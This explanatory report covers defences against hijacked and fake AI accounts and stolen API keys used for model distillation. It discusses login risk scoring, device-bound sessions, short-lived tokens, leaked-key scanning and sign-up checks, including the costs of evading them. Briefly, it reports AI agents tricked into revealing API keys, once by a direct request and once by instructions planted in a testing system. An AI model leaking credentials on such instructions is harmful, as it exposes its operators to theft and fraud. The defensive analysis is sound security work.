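Wiefling and colleagues tested the simpler version on 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million customers of Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company. Telenor's security team had identified 87 successful logins as takeovers. To catch 68 of them (78 per cent), the service would have to challenge about one in six logins by a typical owner with 12 past logins. To catch 72 takeovers, it would have to challenge more than half of that owner's logins, and to catch 78 takeovers, all of them.

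Takeovers were also very rare, with 87 known cases among 12.5 million successful logins, or about one in 144,000. If Telenor had challenged one login in six, it would have issued roughly 2 million challenges to stop 68 takeovers, about 30,000 for each one. Telenor probably missed other takeovers, but even if there were ten times as many, legitimate owners would still face nearly all the challenges. That is acceptable when the challenge is a code that takes a few seconds to enter, but it is far too many false alarms to justify banning the flagged accounts.

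Wiefling and colleagues found that a service needed only eight of an owner's past logins to block 99.5 per cent of simulated thieves who imitated the owner's location and browser, while challenging the typical owner less than half the time. People who seldom log in are challenged more often, because their browser or IP address has often changed since their last login. This may be a problem for AI accounts, because people can stay signed in for months and so build up few logins to compare.

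Researchers disagree about how much attack data helps. Reputation scores clearly improved the LinkedIn results, but Wiefling and colleagues recommend using attack data cautiously or not at all. Their attack data came from failed login attempts, whereas LinkedIn's scores were based on abuse across its whole site, which may explain the difference.

Wiefling and colleagues also suggest measuring how long a signal takes to travel from the server to the user and back. A thief can easily fake a location with a VPN, which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, but the extra distance adds delay. They conclude that the thief would need access to a device in the victim's area. A residential proxy provides that access, although the signal may still take longer if the measurement includes the journey from the proxy to the thief's computer.

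More complicated models have not clearly done better. Wiefling and colleagues tried several machine-learning methods for finding outliers and rejected them, partly because the average customer had only about four logins to learn from. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) describes a newer system that builds separate histories for users, devices and categories of user, then scores each login with one of these methods, an isolation forest. It was tested on data from Los Alamos National Laboratory that included attacks by a red team, people hired to test a system by attacking it. The system scored 0.73 and two simple baselines scored 0.76, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did better at sorting artificial attacks into known categories, but its feature for recognising unfamiliar kinds of attack missed most of them.

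### Second factors and passkeys

Multi-factor authentication requires something besides the password, such as a code from a phone. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic credential stored on a device or physical security key. The owner unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Passkeys resist phishing because the owner has no secret to type into a fake page.

When an OpenAI user adds a passkey, it becomes the default way to sign in, but the user can still choose another method, including the password (*Passkeys to secure your OpenAI account*). Adding a passkey therefore doesn't shut out a thief who has the password, although a second factor might. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a stricter option in *Introducing Advanced Account Security*. The option turns off passwords and recovery by email or text message, shortens sessions and alerts the owner to each login. According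 to OpenAI's help page on the setting, the owner needs two passkeys or security keys and has to wait 48 hours to get back in with a recovery key. Support staff cannot restore access for an owner who loses all their passkeys, security keys and recovery keys.

This setting is optional for most personal accounts and unavailable for enterprise-managed ones. OpenAI has required it since June 2026 for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted security professionals access to more capable and permissive models. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* describes a further requirement for hardware-backed passkeys from September. Yubico sells security keys and is OpenAI's partner in the scheme.

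These documents explain how the protections work, but they don't compare takeover rates for accounts with and without them. Low take-up also limits what any voluntary setting can achieve. Wiefling and colleagues cite figures from around 2021 showing that 2.5 per cent of Twitter users and about 4 per cent of Facebook users had two-factor authentication. The main argument for risk-based challenges is that they cover users who don't have it.

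Claude accounts have no password of their own. Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* lists two login methods, a Google account and a link sent to the owner's email address. An attacker can't use a leaked password to log in to Claude directly, but one who gets into the owner's email can request a login link. Much of the protection against stolen passwords therefore comes from Google or the email provider. Anthropic can still detect that a new session comes from an unfamiliar device.

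### When the thief skips the login

In August 2026 Anthropic warned some customers that someone had been using their Claude accounts through stolen login sessions. The thief had picked the Claude sessions out of data collected by infostealer malware. Kovacs's *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* lists the programs involved, most of which infect Windows computers. Login checks could not have caught the thief, because the stolen sessions were already logged in.

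Some owners would have seen their usage limits refill and then drain while they weren't using Claude. A thief could also spend the owner's money. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) points out that subscribers can buy credits for use beyond their plan's limit and can set Claude to buy more automatically. Anthropic signed out the affected sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. It didn't publish how it detected the thief, how many accounts were involved or what the thief used Claude for. The incident confirms that thieves hijack real Claude accounts for usage, but it doesn't link the hijacking to distillation.

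#### Binding a session to a device

In 2024, Google began testing Device Bound Session Credentials, a defence against stolen sessions. When someone logs in, the browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys, stores the private key in a security chip that doesn't export it, and sends the public key to the website. The site then issues a short-lived session cookie, the browser's form of a session token. To renew it, the browser has to prove that it holds the private key. A thief can copy the cookie but can't renew it from another computer, so the copy soon expires.

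*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) announced the feature's public release in Chrome for Windows in April. It reports that Google has seen a "significant reduction" in session theft on protected sessions, but gives no figure and describes no comparison group. In May, Google turned the feature on by default for business customers and made it available to people with personal accounts, according to *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026).

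Websites have to add support for device binding themselves. Neither Anthropic's *Configuring session security settings* nor OpenAI's description of Advanced Account Security mentions it. Signing in to Claude through a protected Google account doesn't extend the protection to Claude, because Claude then issues its own session. Google is working on a way to extend the binding to other sites that use its login.

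Device-bound sessions also need suitable hardware, which Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* estimated in 2024 that about half of desktop users had. Malware can still misuse a session from the victim's own computer, though Google expects malware that has to act there to be easier for security software to detect. This would also be awkward for a reseller, who would have to keep the infected computer available instead of copying a token into a pool.

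Coding tools and other programs outside the browser need a different protection. Okta recommends a method called Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession, which lets only the original application use an access token.

#### Ending sessions sooner

A shorter session limits how long a thief can use it. Business administrators can make Claude users sign in again after a fixed period, which ranges from one to 28 days depending on the type of account. Otherwise, a Claude session lasts as long as the user stays active, and a thief's activity may well keep it open.

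Okta's batch of stolen data gives some idea of how much expiry helps. Only 29 per cent of the Anthropic tokens were still in date when the batch appeared, compared with 94 per cent of the Google ones, though Google may have bound some of those sessions to a device. Expiry helps less when a site also gives the browser a longer-lasting token for obtaining new ones, as many do, because an infostealer can copy both.

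#### Checking again during the session

Providers can also repeat the login comparison during a session. Okta sells a service that reassesses a session when its IP address or device changes and can sign the user out of several applications at once. Thieves try to avoid such checks by using special browsers that load the stolen session and let them choose a matching proxy.

OpenAI combines several signals. Its *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’* lists unexpected locations or devices, sudden spikes in activity, changes to settings and an unusual number of simultaneous sessions. OpenAI may also restrict some features when it sends an alert. It advises people whose restrictions persist to turn off VPNs, Apple's Private Relay and automation tools, which suggests that ordinary privacy software can trigger the system.

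Simultaneous sessions are especially useful evidence after a token theft, because the owner is often still using the account. Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* describes a page where Claude users can see the browser, operating system and approximate location of each session and end any of them.

Turning on multi-factor authentication doesn't cancel existing logins, so OpenAI tells users to reset the password first if someone else has got into their account. Signing out everywhere can take up to 30 minutes. Claude Code has its own tokens, which owners can remove on a separate settings page, according to Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions*. If an infostealer is still on the owner's computer, it can steal the next session too.

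### What the person does after logging in

Email security companies have long dealt with thieves who hold a valid login. Their products track whom a person usually writes to, at what times and from which devices, and check for changes. Someone who breaks into an accountant's mailbox might log in from a new device, create a rule that hides incoming replies, and ask a customer to pay into a different bank account. The accountant might have a good reason to do any one of these things, but doing all three within an hour would be very unusual.

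AI providers could use the same approach, since they know how each account normally uses the model.

| Change in a mailbox | Similar change in an AI account | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A burst of messages to strangers | Daily requests rise from five to 500 | The owner has installed a coding agent |
| Messages in an unfamiliar language | Prompts in a language the owner has never used | The owner is translating something |
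| Unexpected payment requests | Recipes and emails give way to grading model outputs | The owner has a new job |
| Access through a new mail program | A new tool, or one that misstates what it is | The owner is trying out other software |
| A new forwarding rule | A new API key or higher spending limit | The owner is building an app |

Software that sends a false identity to the provider's servers is particularly useful evidence. Anthropic prohibits such tools, and few ordinary customers would have reason to use one. A provider could look for them by comparing the identity a program reports with how it behaves.

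To combine such changes into one score, a provider can describe each account's week as a list of numbers, such as the requests in each hour and the share in each language. Principal component analysis finds a small number of patterns that account for most of the variation among normal users. The provider then reconstructs the week from those patterns alone and adds up the squared differences between the original numbers and the reconstructed ones. A large total means that the week doesn't resemble normal use. The provider needs no examples of distillation to compute this score, but can't tell from it whether the account is being used by a distiller or by a customer with unusual habits.

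Comparing an account's activity with its owner's history matters as much as comparing it with other users' activity. An extra 26 exchanges a day, the average per account in Alibaba's spring 2026 campaign, would be a large change for someone who normally has three, but would add only about 5 per cent to the activity of a programmer who has 500. Language and task type would be better evidence on the programmer's account, unless the distiller was also collecting programming work.

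Few tests of this idea on AI accounts have been published, and results from other products are hard to apply to them. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) combined anomaly detection with risk levels set by experts, and found abuse of a security product ten times more effectively in its data. But people use a security product for a fairly narrow set of jobs and a chatbot for almost anything, so a sudden change of subject in a chatbot account is much weaker evidence that someone else is using it.

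### Hijacked, fake and shared accounts

All these comparisons require a record of the owner's past use. They work for a hijacked account because the thief's device, location or requests differ from the owner's.

A newly created fake account has no earlier owner whose logins can be compared with later ones. Freeman and colleagues say that their model isn't designed for accounts without a login history, and they left such accounts out of their tests. Waiting for a history to build up doesn't help, because the account merchant's logins become the normal pattern. An account that has always connected through the same proxy and sent the same kind of request would look consistent. Since most of the documented distillation accounts appear to be new fakes, takeover detection would have missed most of them however well it worked.

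When an owner sells access, the provider may see the same sudden change as in a hijacking: a new device, a different country and far more requests. OpenAI warns that sharing an account may trigger its suspicious-activity alerts, so it evidently can't always distinguish sharing from hijacking by these signals. A subscription that several people have shared from the start may show no change.

Activity after the provider secures the account can help to separate these cases. If the strange requests stop and the owner carries on as before, the account was probably hijacked. If the requests return each time the owner logs back in, the owner may be selling access or may still have an infostealer on the computer. Anthropic can require people to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. That check might stop a thief who can't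 pose as the owner, but a seller could pass it and hand the account back to the buyer.

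## Preventing the theft and reuse of API keys

Anyone with a copy of an API key can use it. The provider doesn't ask for a second factor, because the requests come from software and nobody is there to type in a code. A thief with a stolen password still has to go through a login that the provider can examine, and a stolen session token eventually expires, but many API keys keep working until someone deletes them.

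The owner of a stolen key may not notice the theft for weeks. In March 2026 a thief took a key from METR, the AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits, and used it for three weeks. METR (2026) explained that its tests normally consume huge numbers of tokens and produce many spurious errors, so heavy use didn't look strange to its staff. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so it received no bill that would have alerted staff, and it had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

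Some thieves also try to avoid notice. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.

### How many keys leak, and how fast thieves use them

The largest count comes from GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81 per cent on the year before. About 113,000 of them were DeepSeek keys, which are no use to someone distilling Claude. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns against treating such vendor figures as a census, because they depend on what the vendor counts as a secret and how it removes duplicates. The count may also include keys that no longer work or that nobody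 has abused.

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched copies of about 10 million websites from September 2025 and found 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys. Of these, 181 still worked when tested, and they appeared on 256 websites. Across all 14 services in the study, working credentials had been public for an average of 12 months.

GitGuardian found much higher survival rates, with 64 per cent of the secrets that leaked in 2022 still working in 2026, along with 77 per cent of those that leaked in 2025. These figures cover every kind of secret, whereas Demir and colleagues looked at apparent OpenAI keys on websites and found that only 17 per cent worked. Part of the gap may come from the method, because Demir and colleagues started with every string in the right format, including some that may never have been valid. But AI keys may also stop working sooner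 than other secrets. *Leaked key sociology*, a programmer's small test on student GitHub accounts, found that Google refused requests made with most of the leaked Gemini keys.

Thieves find exposed credentials quickly. When Entro, another security vendor, deliberately leaked working Amazon keys, the first attempt to probe them came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest, according to its *LLMjacking in the Wild*. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) used decoy servers to measure how soon thieves try credentials after taking them. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of fake Amazon credentials and within ten seconds tried them on the cheapest of Amazon's own text models. The same machine also searched for the settings files in which AI coding tools keep their keys. Both experiments used Amazon credentials, so the timing may differ for keys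 issued by OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Replacing permanent keys

A company can avoid most of this by having no permanent key to leak. Workload identity federation lets a program prove who it is with an identity it already has, usually from the cloud platform it runs on. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the exchange:

1. The cloud platform gives the program a signed statement of its identity, such as "the billing program on this company's production servers".
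2. The program sends the statement to Anthropic, which verifies the signature and compares the details with a rule that the customer has written.
3. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token. It lasts an hour by default, and customers can choose anything from one minute to 24 hours.
4. The program repeats the exchange before the token expires.

If a programmer accidentally publishes one of these tokens, a thief has by default at most an hour to use it. The protection is weaker when the thief controls the machine, because the thief can keep requesting new tokens from it. METR's thief had added their own login key to the compromised server, so short-lived tokens would have helped METR only if the thief had used them elsewhere, or after METR shut the server down.

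Anthropic made workload identity federation generally available in June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes an equivalent for its API and a test version for its coding agent, Codex. Permanent Claude keys still work alongside the new tokens, so customers who switch have to delete their old keys. If Anthropic's software finds an old key on the machine, it silently uses that key instead of the token. A developer's article, *Your AI Agent Doesn't Need an API Key*, says customers can also disable keys for a whole Anthropic workspace.

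Both companies let customers restrict what a token can do. This protects well against a thief who wants to read files or change settings, but it does little against distillation. A distiller only needs to send prompts and receive answers, and almost any useful credential allows that. Giving each program its own identity helps more, because the company can shut one off without stopping the others and can see which program's usage has changed.

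AI agents give thieves a new way to steal keys. The thief who stole METR's key got it by asking an agent on the exposed server to reveal it. Anthropic describes another case, in which a criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's testing system, which then revealed the vendor's keys for several model providers. The criminal used similar techniques to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. One remedy is to keep credentials where the agent can't read them. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a system in which a gateway can decrypt a user's credentials after the request has left the agent, so the agent never has them in readable form.

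### Credentials that need a private key

A short-lived token still works for anyone who copies it before it expires. Proof-of-possession credentials prevent this by also requiring the program to prove that it holds a private key, which it never sends. Google's device-bound browser sessions work the same way, and two standards provide credentials of this kind.

Mutual TLS builds the proof into the encrypted connection. On an ordinary secure website, only the server presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. With mutual TLS, the customer's program does so too. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, specifies how to tie a token to that certificate. The provider links the token to a fingerprint of the certificate and rejects any request that uses the token over a connection with a different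 certificate.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the method that Okta recommends for coding tools, puts the proof in each request instead. In the standard, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), the program creates a pair of keys and the provider ties the token to the public key. The program then uses the private key to sign a new proof for every request, covering the address it is calling, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. Someone who steals only the token can't sign these proofs, but an attacker who can run code inside the program can still use the private key there, or sign proofs with future dates and take them away. Servers can prevent the use of these pre-signed proofs by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that they have recently issued.

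Support for certificates varies between companies. Any OpenAI API customer can require them, and OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* explains that requests then need a certificate as well as the usual key or token. OpenAI also issues tokens in exchange for a certificate, but according to its *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates*, the token isn't tied to that certificate and can be used with any other that the customer's settings accept. This still stops an outsider who has copied only the token, but it might not stop someone who has broken into another of the customer's servers.

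xAI, which makes the Grok models, offers mutual TLS to enterprise customers who ask for it, according to xAI's *mTLS Authentication*. Anthropic's federation guide describes short-lived tokens without any binding to a private key.

Google Cloud goes furthest, though only for agents that run on its own platform. It gives each agent a certificate that lasts 24 hours and binds the agent's access tokens to that certificate. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* says that Google enforces mutual TLS and DPoP by default for agents behind its gateway, which is still in preview, and that customers can opt out. However, according to *Authenticate your AI agents*, also from Google Cloud, services on Cloud Run call each other with unbound identity tokens unless the developer chooses otherwise.

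These methods protect honest customers from key theft. They have no effect on the fraudulent accounts behind most documented distillation, because a reseller who opens an account can create a certificate for it.

### Finding leaked keys and revoking them

Secret scanners search code for strings that match the format of a known provider's keys. Keys are much easier to identify when that format is distinctive. Demir and colleagues' scanner flagged 1.9 million possible GitHub tokens, but only 119 were live, because its search pattern also matched many ordinary web identifiers. For Telegram, whose tokens are easy to recognise, 85 per cent of the results were live.

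GitHub can also check whether a leaked key still works, so that the owner can deal with working keys first. In 2025, GitHub extended these checks to keys for xAI, OpenRouter and Replicate (*Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors*). GitHub's push protection tries to block secrets before the code becomes public, but GitGuardian found that keys from newer AI companies were much more likely to get past it.

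Scanning source code misses keys that leak elsewhere. In Demir and colleagues' study, 62 per cent of the leaks in JavaScript appeared only in the bundled files that build tools produce when a developer publishes a site. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined apps on platforms for sharing AI models, and found 357 leaked tokens in software images on Hugging Face and 393 on Replicate. It also found 138 apps that logged credentials such as OpenAI keys.

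Warning the owner of a leaked key often isn't enough. In 2025 an xAI employee published a key that gave access to internal models. GitGuardian alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April, according to Krebs on Security's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025).

Demir and colleagues saw the same problem on a larger scale when they warned the owners of about 1,700 websites. Within two weeks, the number of credentials visible on the sites had halved, but owners had revoked only 26 per cent of the live ones, rising to 44 per cent after nearly six months. OpenAI customers removed keys from their sites fastest, with a 71 per cent drop in two weeks, but many left the keys active. Removing a key from a page doesn't make it safe, because thieves may already have copied it and web archives may keep the old page.

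The provider can avoid this delay by revoking leaked keys itself, but the customer's product may then stop working without warning. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners leave leaked keys active because they use the same key for several purposes and replacing it would be expensive. A short interruption is probably less harmful than leaving a key active when a thief could use it to run up thousands of dollars of charges in an afternoon.

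Deleting an API key doesn't always disable it immediately. Researchers at the security company Aikido found that deleted Google API keys could keep working for up to 23 minutes (Johnson, 2026, *Threat hunters find Google API keys still usable 23 minutes after deletion*).

### Limiting what a thief can do with a live key

With a network allowlist, the provider accepts a key only from certain internet addresses. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* lets a customer enter up to 50 addresses or ranges, and changes can take up to 15 minutes to apply. Allowlists suit companies whose servers have fixed addresses. They are harder to use when programmers work from home or when cloud servers keep changing addresses, and they don't stop a thief who sends requests through one of the company's own servers. OpenAI's allowlist also doesn't cover the website where customers manage their accounts, so it can't keep out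 a thief who has stolen a developer's login.

Spending caps limit the loss from a stolen key but don't prevent the theft. They also let the thief shut down the owner's product by using up their shared allowance. Alerts give the owner a chance to act before the cap is reached, if the threshold is close enough to normal use and someone reads them. After suffering a theft, METR added spending alerts where it could and worked to remove the false alarms that had led its staff to ignore warnings.

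Replacing keys on a schedule, known as rotation, is most useful against thieves who store keys or sell them later. It is too slow to stop the thieves that hrbrmstr observed. Even if a company replaces its keys every night, a thief can use a key that leaks at nine in the morning for most of the day. As with stolen sessions, replacing a key also fails if the thief's malware is still on the machine.

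Companies can also plant decoy credentials, which have no legitimate use, and raise an alarm when someone tries one. A thief who tests every stolen credential within seconds will set off the alarm almost immediately.

### A leaked key, hour by hour

Suppose a programmer accidentally publishes a company's key on GitHub at 09:00 on a Friday. A thief finds it 17 minutes later, the average in Entro's experiment, and uses it to spend $1,200 an hour, roughly the average rate in the METR theft. The other details are invented, and the sums exclude the company's own usage.

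| Time | No limits | Alert at $200, daily cap of $500 | Allowlist and automatic revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 09:17 | The thief's first request works | The thief's first request works | The provider refuses the thief's address |
| 09:27 | Thief has spent $200 | The company receives an alert | No loss |
| 09:30 | Thief has spent $260 | Thief has spent $260 | The provider finds the key and revokes it; the company's program stops |
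| 09:42 | Thief has spent $500 | The cap stops both the thief and the company's program | Program still down |
| 10:00 | Thief has spent $860 | Staff replace the key | Staff replace the key |
| Monday 09:00 | Staff notice a loss of about $86,000 | Total loss $500 | No loss |

The figures in the middle column assume that someone reads the alert on Friday. If nobody did, the cap would reset each midnight and the thief could take $2,000 by Monday morning, while the company's program would be offline for most of the weekend. In the first column, a 23-minute delay in deleting the key would add another $460.

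With workload identity, the programmer would have had no permanent key to publish. A one-hour token issued at 09:00 and published immediately would have cost the company up to $860 before it expired. If the token also required a private key that stayed on the server, the thief could not have used it.

### What customers and providers can each do

Customers are responsible for most of these controls. They decide where to store keys, which addresses to allow, how much each program can spend and whether to move to short-lived tokens. In the thefts that Anthropic investigated, the keys came from customers' systems, and Anthropic says that the attackers never compromised its own systems.

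But customers can only use the controls that a provider offers, and many will never change the default settings. METR, for example, had no option to cap its key. At Google, older keys that customers had put on public websites could also give access to Gemini. The United Nations University reports that Google began blocking exposed keys from Gemini and promised to restrict new keys by default, block leaked ones automatically and notify their owners. Google had not finished fixing the underlying cause by 19 February 2026.

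Providers also decide how easily outsiders can report a leak. The non-profit Consumer Reports runs a scanner that automatically sends exposed keys to OpenAI, Google and the payment company Stripe. Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* says that other major issuers make reporting exposed keys harder.

Only the provider can see how thieves use keys from many customers at once. A thief checking a batch of stolen keys might send one tiny request with each. No individual owner would notice, but the provider would see a single address using the keys of 50 unrelated companies within a minute. A careful thief could spread the checks over many addresses, but would still have to avoid other similarities between the requests, such as an identical test prompt.

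## Checks on new accounts, payments and identity

A provider's first chance to stop a fake account is at sign-up, where it can use methods that banks and online shops developed against fake customers. Takeover detection can't catch these accounts because they were fake from the start.

### Scoring a new account

Fraud teams give each sign-up a risk score based on the email address, phone number, payment card, device and network. They ask for more evidence only when the score is inconclusive, as they do with logins. Socure's *What Fake Accounts Are Really Costing AI Platforms* argues that this saves most legitimate users from extra checks, though Socure sells such checks.

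One simple way to calculate the score is to multiply odds:

odds of fraud = (fraudulent sign-ups ÷ honest sign-ups) × r₁ × r₂ × …

For each warning sign, r is how many times more common the sign is among fraudulent sign-ups than among honest ones. In this invented example, one sign-up in 100 is fraudulent, so the starting odds of fraud are 1 to 99, and r is 15 for a throwaway email address, 10 for an internet-based phone number and 4 for a virtual payment card. The example assumes that ordinary details leave the odds unchanged.

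| Sign-up | Odds of fraud | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Throwaway email, internet phone number, virtual card | 15 × 10 × 4 ÷ 99 = 6.1 | 86% |
| Throwaway email, ordinary mobile number, virtual card | 15 × 4 ÷ 99 = 0.61 | 38% |
| Year-old email, ordinary mobile number, virtual card | 4 ÷ 99 = 0.04 | 4% |

The fraudster goes from almost certain refusal to looking nearly normal by buying a better phone number and an older email address. Like the login score, the formula treats the warning signs as independent, which is unfair to some honest people. Someone who dislikes giving out personal data may use a throwaway address, a virtual card and an internet phone number together, and the formula counts that one habit three times.

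### What it costs to pass each check

| Check | What looks suspicious | What a distiller needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | A new address, or a domain that hands out temporary inboxes | An older address at an ordinary email provider | Throwaway addresses are usually free; older ones cost more |
| Phone | An internet-based number, or one that another account has used | A code sent to a physical SIM card | On average $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan |
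| Card | One card on several accounts, or a card from a different country | A separate card for each account | The issuer's fees, plus whatever the account spends |
| Device | Many accounts on one device | More devices, or software that imitates them | Depends on how many accounts each device can hold |
| Network | A data centre, a known VPN or an unsupported country | A residential proxy | Usually charged by the amount of data |

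The phone prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge to receive a verification code for a customer. Many of these sellers run "SIM farms" with thousands of SIM cards. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The index's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the platforms covered, but the published prices are averages across many platforms, not prices for ChatGPT or Claude accounts.

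Cheap verification codes often fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. They attribute much of the difference to the type of number. Virtual numbers often carry data linking them to a business messaging service, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM from an ordinary phone company is much harder to tell from a real customer's. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, still called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

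Anthropic's rules force fraudsters towards the more expensive kind of phone number. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, every new Claude user needs a mobile number from a supported country. Anthropic rejects internet-based numbers and numbers that another account has already used. By contrast, OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that people no longer need a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT, although customers still need one to create their first API key.

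Even an ordinary mobile number doesn't prove that its owner is signing up. Trend Micro's *SMS PVA* describes a service that used malware on Android phones to intercept verification messages. The numbers looked genuine because they belonged to real people, who might later be unable to open an account with their own number.

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. But strict rules in Japan don't protect a provider that also accepts British numbers, which a distiller can buy for ten cents. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned third-party registrations, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but continued to sell numbers from other countries.

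Virtual cards cause a similar problem for payment checks. They are card numbers that a bank or payment company issues without a plastic card, often so that a customer can use a different one for each purchase. The payment goes through normally, and a limit on accounts per card doesn't catch someone who uses a new card number for each account. The first digits of the number still identify the issuer, so a provider can notice when an unusually large share of new accounts use cards from one company. It can't refuse all virtual cards, because cautious shoppers and ordinary businesses use them too.

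By November 2026, OpenAI had limited how many paid ChatGPT accounts people could use on one device or pay for with one card. The German IT consultancy ctsd explains in *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026) that OpenAI recognises devices by their fingerprint, a combination of technical details, so switching browsers or using a VPN isn't an easy way round the limit. Logging out of one account doesn't make room for another. OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds. The measure targets people who combine several cheap subscriptions to get more usage, but should also make account pools more expensive to run. If the limit were three accounts per device, for example, a pool of 5,000 subscriptions would need at least 1,667 devices or convincing imitations of them.

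Blocking suspicious networks is harder. CNAS says that resellers replace blocked servers faster than providers can update their blacklists, and that the same infrastructure carries legitimate business traffic.

People can also avoid sign-up checks by buying an account that has already passed them. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* found shops selling Amazon cloud accounts, as well as Google advertising accounts with a "high trust" status for between £5 and €300. An Amazon account could be useful to a distiller because Amazon sells access to Claude.

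### How Alibaba's accounts got past the checks

Alibaba's first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, combined residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards. Each got round a different set of checks:

- Residential proxies defeat blocks on unsupported countries and on data-centre addresses. They don't change the device, and they can still give an account away if its network location doesn't match its phone number or card.
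- Disposable email addresses satisfy a check that the user can receive messages, and they give every account a different address. A provider that looks up the age of the address or keeps a list of disposable domains should notice many of them.
- Virtual cards get past the requirement for a working payment method and any limit on accounts per card. They also avoid one risk of stolen cards, which is that the real cardholder will see the charge and dispute it.

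None of these would get an account past Anthropic's phone check. Anthropic doesn't say how Alibaba's accounts passed it, or whether all of them had to. If each account needed a number, 5,000 successful verifications would cost about $500 at the average British price, $1,300 at the American price or $24,650 at the Japanese price. If the buyer also had to pay for failed attempts, and only 21 per cent worked, the American cost would rise to about $6,200. Even $24,650 is a small expense for a company the size of Alibaba.

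Moonshot's accounts appeared to be mostly in Singapore and Japan, which suggests that the high price of Japanese phone numbers did not deter whoever supplied them. Or the supplier may have used cheaper numbers from another country and only routed the traffic through Japan. In that case, comparing each account's phone number with its network location could have revealed the mismatch.

Resellers plan for losing accounts. CNAS found that CloseAI, which calls itself Asia's largest enterprise transfer platform, lists a "ban cost" alongside its operating expenses. If sign-up checks add only a dollar or two to the cost of each replacement account, a reseller can pass that on to its customers. It would have much more trouble if every replacement account needed a different person's passport.

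### Checking who the customer is

In April 2025, OpenAI's website described a new identity check for organisations seeking access to its most advanced models (Singh, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, 2025). Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* connects the plan with an earlier investigation into a group linked to DeepSeek. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected OpenAI to use the check to block developers from certain countries and to tie each developer to one organisation.

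OpenAI currently uses two checks, described in *API Organization Verification*, and a customer may need one or both depending on the product. For the business check, the organisation gives its legal name, address and, if asked, a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official records, examine documents and screen the organisation for legal and other risks. For the identity check, a person photographs an original government ID from a supported country and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so a single employee can't verify a whole pool of accounts.

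Similarly, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs, which are easier to copy or alter than a physical document. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may run the check when someone tries to use certain features, during routine "platform integrity checks", or when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country.

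OpenAI lets customers who aren't approved during verification keep the access they already have, so a distiller could continue to collect answers from any model that doesn't require verification. Anthropic bans accounts that fail a check triggered by signs of abuse, which is a greater threat to a distiller's existing pool of accounts but depends on detecting those signs first.

Anthropic has also tightened its vetting of the educational, security-research and start-up accounts that fraudsters had favoured. It didn't say in its February announcement what applicants now have to prove. These applicants are hard to vet by their record, because a real start-up may be a month old, with no revenue and one employee. A university email address is better evidence, but a student can share it or have it stolen.

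### Borrowed identities and shell companies

A document and a live selfie can show that a real person was present at the check, but not who will use the account afterwards. Someone can be paid to verify an account and then hand it over. One of the shops DomainTools examined sells TikTok accounts that have already passed China's real-name check, so a market for verified accounts exists on at least one other platform. There is no comparable public evidence on how many verified Claude or OpenAI accounts change hands, or at what price.

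Providers can make these sales riskier by asking for a new selfie at unpredictable times. The seller would then have to remain available, and a reseller with 5,000 accounts would have to keep track of 5,000 people. But each request would also interrupt honest customers, and some sellers would cooperate for as long as they were paid.

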